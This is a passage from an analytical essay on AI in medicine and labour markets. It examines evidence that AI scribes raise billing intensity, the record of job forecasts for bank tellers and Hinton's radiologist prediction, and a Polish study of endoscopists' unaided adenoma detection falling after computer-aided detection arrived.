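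Bills also grew as electronic records spread. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) cite a study of hospital stays between 2012 and 2016. Hospitals recorded major complications more often and received higher payments, but patients were not correspondingly sicker. The study does not isolate the effect of electronic records. Human coders were still searching the charts then, so this kind of growth began before generative AI.

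### Time and burnout with AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks. Hospitals bought scribes mainly to relieve doctors of typing. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding*.

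The best evidence on time comes from randomised trials. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises one in which Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with doctors' usual methods. Only one scribe reduced documentation time, by 9.5 per cent. Both improved some measures of burnout but made clinically significant errors. Doctors have to catch these errors, which could become harder if they lose practice at writing notes themselves. A second trial, also at a single site, found that total time in the record fell, but work outside working hours did not fall significantly after outliers were excluded.

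Rotenstein and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes (about 10 per cent) on notes per eight patient hours and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt, so the results may not apply to less keen clinicians.

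Surveys of burnout have found much larger effects. In one study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after a month with an AI scribe. In another study, the share at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, fell from 50.6 to 29.4 per cent in six weeks, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. Both studies surveyed clinicians before and after adoption but had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the fall.

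Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians* reports that 86.5 per cent of doctors in a study at the University of California, San Francisco felt they spent less time on notes, but their impressions bore little relation to the time they had actually saved. Scribes may make the work less tiring without making it much shorter.

The newest results are similar. In November, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarised a study that found a modest saving of time but also longer notes, which affect what insurers pay.

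### How a longer note becomes a larger bill

Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses and services recorded on a medical bill, which determine the payment. American insurers usually pay doctors a separate fee for each visit, with five levels for patients the practice already knows. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent, and the doctor's note is the evidence for both. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a sum that depends on the diagnosis, and a recorded complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group.

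Doctors who write their own notes often leave things out. Dashevsky (2026), a physician, gives the example of a patient with a chronic cough, slightly low sodium and a recent change of diuretic. The doctor manages all three problems but may bill for only one. An AI scribe's note will probably include all three. Some products also prompt the doctor to decide whether to add a diagnosis that came up in conversation, according to Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge*.

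Suppose that a practice has five doctors, each with 4,400 visits a year, and that scribes move one visit in ten up by one level. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in fee between codes. Medicare's step from the third level to the fourth, a common one, is near the top of that range. At $40, the practice's extra income is

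5 × 4,400 × 0.10 × $40 = $88,000 a year.

At $10 it would be $22,000. A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user a month, according to NIHCM's *Hannah Neprash on Ambient AI Scribes*, an interview with a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota. Scribes for the five doctors would cost $18,000 to $30,000 a year. If a scribe costs $400 a month and the fee difference is $40, it pays for itself by raising the level of ten visits a month, or about one in 37.

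This gives practices a reason to use scribes for billing even if they bought the scribes to save time. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) reports that vendors first promoted scribes as a way to save doctors time and now also advertise the extra revenue. A flat fee, such as the one Medicare paid for each dialysis session, would not reward a longer note.

### The UCSF study

Researchers at UCSF compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, using almost 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. They measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to set the fee for each service. Adopters billed 5.8 per cent more units per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at 2025 Medicare rates. Two private donors, Ken and Kathy Hao, funded part of the work.

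Adopters also saw 2.8 per cent more patients. If the two percentages have comparable baselines, units per visit rose by about 3 per cent (1.058 ÷ 1.028 = 1.029), so extra visits account for roughly half of the 5.8 per cent gain in units. The rest could come from more complex care, fuller notes or inflated bills, and the researchers could not tell which. The study covers one health system and doctors who volunteered early.

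Estimates of the revenue gain vary widely. At Medicare rates, the UCSF figure is about $254 a month per doctor, while Rotenstein and colleagues found $167, which is less than a scribe costs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes an October study by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. A single system's gain is weak evidence of the average, particularly if the system was an unusual success.

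### Trilliant Health's six health systems

Trilliant Health, a research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, published its own analysis of six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits by existing patients billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. For new patients, the share rose by 12 to 20 points, reaching 80 per cent at one system.

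The analysis has no comparison group, and scribes became common only near the end of the period it covers. The billing rules also changed midway through, in 2021. In an earlier study, Trilliant found that one of the two upper codes for existing patients grew from 38.5 to 45.0 per cent of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. The two studies do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that much of the rise would have happened without scribes.

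Trilliant concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among software companies or unrelated hospitals. This is not a strong argument, because hospitals facing the same payment rules can all start billing more aggressively without consulting one another. Its other suggestion, that doctors used to bill for less work than they did, is more plausible. Some left things out of their notes, and others may have chosen a low billing code for fear of prosecution.

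### Blue Health Intelligence's 2.3 billion dollars

Wennberg and colleagues work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies insure about one in three Americans. They examined claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of stays coded as complex grew fastest, it rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the others. Grouping hospitals by their growth guarantees some difference between the groups, so this comparison alone proves little.

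Their more telling example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis was spreading fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent of maternity stays, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. In other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9 to 8.2 per cent. The first group began at half the others' rate, which suggests that it had been missing or not recording real cases. But catching up cannot explain why it ended at one and a half times their rate.

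Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimates $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years, including $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. Analysts looked at hospitals that had disclosed their use of AI, or whose vendors had, and then found others nationwide with the same pattern of rising codes. If the total includes those other hospitals, the analysts took rising codes as evidence of AI use and so assumed part of what they were trying to show. The association does not explain how it calculated the outpatient sum, and its members would benefit if hospitals billed less.

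According to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*, a further analysis published by the association in September 2026 found that rising coding intensity cost its companies about $942 million between 2023 and 2025. More than 55,000 additional complex cases accounted for $653 million of this, or about $11,800 each. The hospitals where coding intensity grew fastest coded more bowel operations as complex, but intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations were no more common there. The analysis measures the growth in coding more directly than AI's contribution to it.

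### Work always done, or bills without more care

These results could mean that bills now reflect work doctors always did, or that bills have risen without more care or more accurate diagnosis. Vendors give the first explanation, saying their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Neprash thinks the truth is "probably somewhere in between", according to *Payer study* (2026) from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

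The insurers' main evidence is that treatment did not increase, but this is consistent with both readings. Treatment would stay flat while the diagnosis spread if doctors had always treated the anaemia but failed to record it, or if hospitals were recording anaemia that patients did not have.

The lack of growth in treatment is mainly evidence against a different explanation, that patients have become sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) supports that explanation with a 5 per cent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a measure of how ill hospital patients are. But the index depends on the diagnoses that hospitals bill for, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

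Checking whether the added diagnoses are true would provide better evidence. Independent reviewers could take a random sample of bills from before and after clinicians started using a scribe and compare them with test results and, where possible, recordings of the visits. If scribes mainly correct omissions, the later bills should be more accurate, some codes should go down as well as up, and the rise should level off once the omissions are gone.

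One insurer tried a limited version of this by auditing maternity cases at a hospital system where anaemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity stays in two years. It found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the best evidence for the second reading, but the insurer chose an extreme case and used its own specialist. HFMA's Shawn Stack said in response to the wider study that doctors often treat such anaemia with iron or observation. His reply addresses the point about transfusions but doesn't explain why most of the audited cases failed to meet the clinical criteria.

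Researchers could also give scribes to randomly chosen doctors and compare their bills, as well as their hours, with those of other doctors. Neprash has a 2026 grant to study how scribes affect the number of visits, the diagnoses recorded and total spending, according to NIHCM's *The Effect of Ambient AI Scribes on Productivity, Coding Intensity, and Spending*. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026) describes the overall effect on health spending as uncertain.

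### Insurers' responses

TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* describes a workshop that the Peterson institute held with health systems, insurers and technology companies. Some insurers are already cutting payment rates or lowering codes across the board. Others use AI to find doctors who bill at the upper levels unusually often and automatically reduce those claims.

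The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often reduce billing codes without reading the medical record, and that they often reverse the decision when a provider appeals. The association has an obvious interest, but an automatic rule that reduces unusually high codes will also reduce the codes of honest doctors whose patients are unusually ill. Those doctors then need fuller notes to win an appeal, which gives them another reason to buy an AI scribe.

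The UCSF study found no difference in denied claims between adopters and other doctors, but an insurer can pay a claim at a lower level without denying it. Its data also end in April 2025, before many of these disputes.

Insurers respond to payment rules much as hospitals do. Medicare pays the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses. The hospital association cites a 2025 finding by MedPAC that intensive coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans.

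Forecasts of large savings have continued. Axios cites a projection, published through the National Bureau of Economic Research, that AI could lower American health spending by 5 to 10 per cent within five years, a period that has not yet ended. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told Axios that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI in ways that simplify the payment system.

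## Bank tellers and radiologists: two forecasts of jobs lost to machines

An AI scribe takes over one task within a doctor's job. When a machine can do most of what a worker visibly does, people tend to expect the whole job to disappear. In 2011 President Barack Obama cited the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) quotes him as saying that at a bank "you use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller".

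American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s, and the machines took over two of tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen collected figures on what happened to tellers. According to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which draws on his work, the number of machines grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while teller jobs rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Total American employment grew by about a quarter in those years, so tellers still became a smaller share of the workforce.

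Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less of their time handling cash and more of it selling financial services, particularly to small businesses, which often needed help that a machine could not give.

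These figures do not quite add up to stable employment. If both cover the same years, the number of tellers in urban branches changed by a factor of

(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 = 0.93,

which is a fall of about 7 per cent. Keeping every urban teller would have taken 54 per cent more branches. The national total rose anyway, perhaps because it covers different years and includes smaller towns.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Congress and the states also gave banks a reason to expand by lifting many restrictions on where they could open branches. Bessen had no comparison group of banks without cash machines, so his figures do not show how many of the new branches were due to the machines.

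### Teller jobs after 2007

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics counts tellers in a regular survey. The figures below come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the editions for May 2007 and May 2011, its count for May 2020, and the 2026 edition of its handbook on occupations.

| Year | Tellers |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
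| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Obama's example was wrong about the past, since the United States had more tellers in 2011 than in 1985. But the number was already falling when he spoke, and by 2025 it was 44 per cent below the 2007 figure. So when Bessen published his account of the cash machine years in 2015, it was already out of date as a guide to tellers' prospects.

The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics also missed the fall. Early in the 2010s it projected that teller jobs would grow by 1 per cent, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020, but they fell by about 24 per cent. The bureau correctly expected online and mobile banking to reduce visits to the teller window and the growth of branches to slow, but it greatly underestimated how many teller jobs would be lost as a result. The pandemic explains little of the error, because the bureau builds each year's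 count from three years of surveys.

In its handbook, the bureau now attributes the decline to fewer branches and to customers who deposit cheques by phone. This is a plausible reading of national trends, not the result of a causal study. Phones are a weak explanation for the first part of the decline, between 2007 and 2011, when few people used them for banking and hundreds of American banks failed in the financial crisis. They explain the later part better. Banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had made branches cheaper to run.

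### When higher productivity adds jobs

The number of jobs in an occupation equals its output divided by the output of each worker:

jobs = output ÷ output per worker.

A machine that helps workers raises output per worker. Employment then grows only if demand for that output rises by a larger percentage.

Whether it does depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose 100 people process 1,000 insurance claims a day, ten each, and their wages are the only cost. New software lets each person process 11. The cost of processing a claim falls by about 9 per cent, and competition forces the firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.

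| Price elasticity | Claims a day afterwards | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,154 | 105 |
| 1.0 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,049 | 95 |

In general, if output per worker is multiplied by *A* and the elasticity is *n*, the price is divided by *A*, output is multiplied by *A*ⁿ, and the number of jobs is multiplied by *A*ⁿ⁻¹. Employment rises if *n* is above one and falls if it is below one.

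Bessen gives a case in which demand was very elastic. Over the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, so each weaver could produce 50 times as much. The number of factory weaving jobs nevertheless grew, so factories must have increased their output of cloth more than 50 times. (The count leaves out people who had woven at home by hand.)

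The elasticity can change, however. A household that owns one shirt will buy several more if the price falls, but not once its wardrobe is full. Demand can also change for reasons unrelated to price, as it did when bank customers got smartphones. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how much work a machine can do must therefore forecast demand separately to predict the effect on jobs.

### Hinton's forecast of 2016

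Bessen wrote in 2015 that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist, but he did not conclude that radiologists would lose their jobs.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton is a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing deep learning, in which a computer learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

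The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that none of the other experts on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction, which concerned Hinton's own field, from the advice about training, which also depended on hospitals, laws and labour markets. Hinton knew much less about those. His statement contains three claims, about performance, timing and training, and some have proved more accurate than others.

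AI now reads some images as well as radiologists or better, according to a 2026 review in Knowable Magazine. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI medical devices by December 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. The number of authorisations is weak evidence of how often hospitals use the devices.

Most of these products have been narrow. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who explained in 2025 that a typical product looked for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Products are now becoming broader. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes an FDA-cleared product that checks one CT scan for 14 conditions. Hinton's claim about performance was therefore right for a growing list of tasks, though that list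 does not yet cover everything a radiologist reads.

Even where AI is more accurate than radiologists, the two together may do better than AI alone, because they make different mistakes. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives the example of a tool that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. In practice the gain is smaller, since some nodules are hard for both to find and radiologists sometimes defer to the tool when it is wrong.

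The five-year forecast failed on timing. The ten-year limit passed last month, with AI ahead of radiologists on some images. Hinton has moved the date several times. According to a radiology trainee writing in The New Republic, he gave it another 10 or 15 years in 2023, which means 2033 to 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which he said he had been wrong by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into 15 and move the date to 2031.

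The advice to stop training was the worst of the three claims. Radiology programmes were taking roughly 1,100 trainees a year, and training lasts four years. If they had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, the country would have had more than 6,000 fewer radiologists by 2026, in the middle of a shortage. In Hinton's defence, a student who entered medical school in 2016 is only now finishing training, with a 30-year career ahead. For that student, the advice was about the decades after 2026, so it is too early to judge.

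Gans also co-wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book that discussed Hinton's statement. It listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. It said radiologists' future depended on whether they or other specialists filled those roles. This was a better account of the job than Hinton's, but it was much harder to prove wrong because it gave no numbers or dates.

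In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most of the interpretation. By June 2026 he had moved back toward his original view. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said AI would eventually read nearly all scans and hospitals might consult radiologists on a few tricky ones. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he did not know.

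### Radiologists ten years later

The number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Growth was much faster at the Mayo Clinic, which had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to rise by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

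A recruitment company counted 7,469 open positions for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Gans cites an earlier figure of $520,000 from Mousa, which was 48 per cent higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so most of the increase was inflation, but radiologists' pay still rose in real terms.

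Training places have increased too. Hospitals offered new trainees 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98 per cent of them (AuntMinnie, 2026). But the number of applicants has fallen by 15.5 per cent since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors.

Hinton's forecast may have deterred some people from radiology. The trainee in *The New Republic* knew at least a few who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Merton's fifth reason for failed anticipation, that a prediction can change what it predicts, would then apply in an unusual form, because a warning of too many radiologists would have helped cause a shortage. But programmes filled almost every place between 2022 and 2024, so the number of places, rather than a lack of applicants, limited the supply of new radiologists in those years.

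Experts disagree about how much demand has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research showing that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. In a 2026 article, however, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued that falling use of imaging had allowed the country to meet demand without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarises a reply from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the American College of Radiology founded. The institute argued that the article relied on a study that ended in 2016, and that Medicare patients have had many more CT and MRI scans since then.

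The institute represents a profession that benefits from the belief in a shortage, but it has the better evidence here, because data from before 2016 cannot show what happened afterwards. Vijay Rao, a co-author of the older study, agrees that its findings are not evidence of falling demand today. Waiting times also support the institute's view. In a sample of 2.58 million Medicare scans, the average time to interpretation rose from 0.091 days in 2014 to 0.193 days in 2023, according to HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 Saw Increase in Imaging Turnaround Time* (2026). That is still well under a day, but most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, as one would expect if radiologists had run out of spare capacity.

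### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Many people say the forecast failed because radiologists do much more than read scans. Hinton now agrees. He told Big Technology that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a job interpreting scans all day. According to Mousa, radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

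This explains why radiologists would not disappear, but not why their number has grown. If AI did all the diagnosis instantly, each radiologist would have a third of the working day free, so two could do the work of three. Demand would have to rise by 50 per cent to keep everyone employed. If AI could do 90 per cent of the job, one radiologist could do the work of ten.

The importance of the other tasks also varies among radiologists. Half of radiologists did no image-guided procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). The profession has become more exposed to automated image reading in this respect. A commenter on *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* overlooked the radiologists who do no such procedures in claiming that the job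 is mostly surgery guided by images, which would be hard to automate.

Hinton's other explanation is that healthcare is "elastic", so hospitals do more scans when AI makes reading them cheaper. But demand would have to respond strongly to price to keep all radiologists employed, because their fee is only part of the price of a scan. If the fee is a quarter of the price and radiologists become 10 per cent more productive, the price falls by only about 2.3 per cent, while the number of scans must rise by 10 per cent. That requires an elasticity of about 4. Insured patients also pay little of the price themselves, so a small reduction is unlikely to persuade many of them to have a scan.

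The evidence on delays also counts against this explanation. If AI had made reading scans quick and cheap, patients should have waited less for results, but they waited longer. Hospitals also need technologists to operate the scanners, and faster reading doesn't increase their number. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and O'Donnell (2026) estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

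Scan volumes seem to respond to doctors' incentives. A study of 24.2 million Medicare office visits found that the odds of a scan were 188 per cent higher when doctors interpreted the scans they ordered, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026). These doctors can charge for the interpretation, though they may also see patients who need more scans. If AI allowed more doctors to interpret scans themselves, the number of scans could rise while the work for radiologists fell.

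The evidence for the effect of legal rules is clearer. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so a hospital that used AI alone would lose the fee. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one flaw in a model could harm many patients at once. These rules prevent American hospitals from replacing radiologists outright. No one knows how many they would replace without the rules, since no state has tried removing them.

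The ageing of the population is also well documented. The number of Americans aged 65 and over rose by about a quarter between 2016 and 2024, and older people need more scans. This increase, which had nothing to do with AI, could account for much of the demand that people now attribute to cheaper reading of scans. It would have pushed up radiologists' pay even if Hinton had made no forecast.

A simpler possibility is that AI has not yet made radiologists much more productive. The trainee in *The New Republic* had only one rudimentary AI program at work in 2024. Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, says it saves them close to an hour a shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would raise output by about 11 per cent, which a few years of growing demand could absorb. If so, the survival of radiologists' jobs is weak evidence about what will happen when the gain is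 larger.

### Wrong or only early

Some hospital leaders think the technology is ready and only regulation prevents its use. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if the rules allowed it. He proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. Hospitals would save money this way, so Katz has an interest in making the change, and radiologists have an interest in preventing it.

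On the same panel, David Lubarsky, the head of another hospital group, said that when the group's AI calls a mammogram normal in a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening. If 50 in 10,000 have it, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Judging the AI therefore requires a comparison with radiologists reading the same images, which Lubarsky did not give.

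Radiologists rejected the proposal. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient deaths. Los Angeles County's director of radiology called Katz's idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. Suhail's statement is also a confident forecast, and events in Europe may soon test it. Blake reports that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification for software that can report normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. Most screening mammograms are normal, so programmes that adopt the software could remove a large share of radiologists' reading.

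American regulators have moved more slowly. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review, to a product from Aidoc (2026) that drafts reports on chest X-rays. A similar product received the same status in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough status is not approval, and Aidoc says that a clinician will still make the final decision on each report. Even if the FDA allowed AI to report alone, hospitals would still need Medicare to pay for the AI's reports.

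If those rules change and radiologists' jobs then decline, Hinton will have been right about the direction but too early. His error in timing would still have mattered to anyone who acted on the forecast, because a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2017 would have been short of them for years. A forecast with no deadline cannot be proved wrong, so "late but not wrong" is a fair defence only if it comes with a new date.

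People also disagree about what radiology implies for other jobs. Gans argues that because radiologists seemed so clearly at risk, their survival should make us more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. That would be a good argument if radiologists had survived open competition with AI, but they have three advantages that few occupations combine: the law requires a doctor's reading, patients are ageing, and limited training places keep down the number of competitors.

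By contrast, Hinton expects AI to replace everyone in call centres, because making calls cheaper to answer will not lead people to make many more of them. His interviewer replied that companies whose AI handles the simple calls now let their staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Herpfer thinks most jobs are fairly safe in the medium run, but makes an exception for AI that can do every task in a job. There would then be no remaining tasks to keep people employed, and their jobs would depend on whether laws or customers still required a person.

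## Loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy and on the flight deck

Some rules, such as those that protect radiologists' jobs, require a doctor to check a machine's work. These rules assume the doctor could do that work unaided. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, and it concerned colonoscopy.

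In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 20 to 26 per cent of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026). Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides whether it is one. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera and look behind the folds.

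The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues reported that each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk that a patient would later develop bowel cancer. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas without making the inspection more thorough, so the link between the rate and cancer risk may be weaker when doctors use AI.

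The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by a relative 20 per cent. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths.

### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, which let the researchers compare the same doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

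The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They carried out 1,443 unaided procedures in the two periods.

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

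If Corley's figure applied, a rate 6 points lower would be associated with about a 20 per cent higher risk of later cancer (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ = 1.20). That probably overstates the harm, because endoscopists still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy, the same as before.

In 2019, the European endoscopists' professional society published a guideline that advised caution about deskilling, though Budzyń and colleagues do not mention any estimate of how much skill might be lost. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had thought there might be a small effect but had not expected such a large fall.

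### Other reasons the rate might have fallen

The study has no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient faster, and the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took.

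The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, but the share who were men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both. They could not adjust as fully for the reason for the examination, because it was missing from the records of 37 per cent of patients.

The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. When a group has an unusually high rate in one short period, luck is often part of the reason, and the rate then tends to fall in the next period regardless of what happens in between.

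The detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before its introduction, though the difference could be due to chance. If AI raises detection by a fifth, as the trials suggest, the rate with AI should have been about 34 per cent, but it was 25.3. A change in patients or workload would explain why both rates were low, and so would deskilling, if doctors were searching less carefully even with the software on.

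Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, especially since these doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on. In a reply to a critical letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating.

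### Longer follow-up in Japan and a trial in Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, tracked how 53 endoscopists' detection changed at a hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed detection software in half its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

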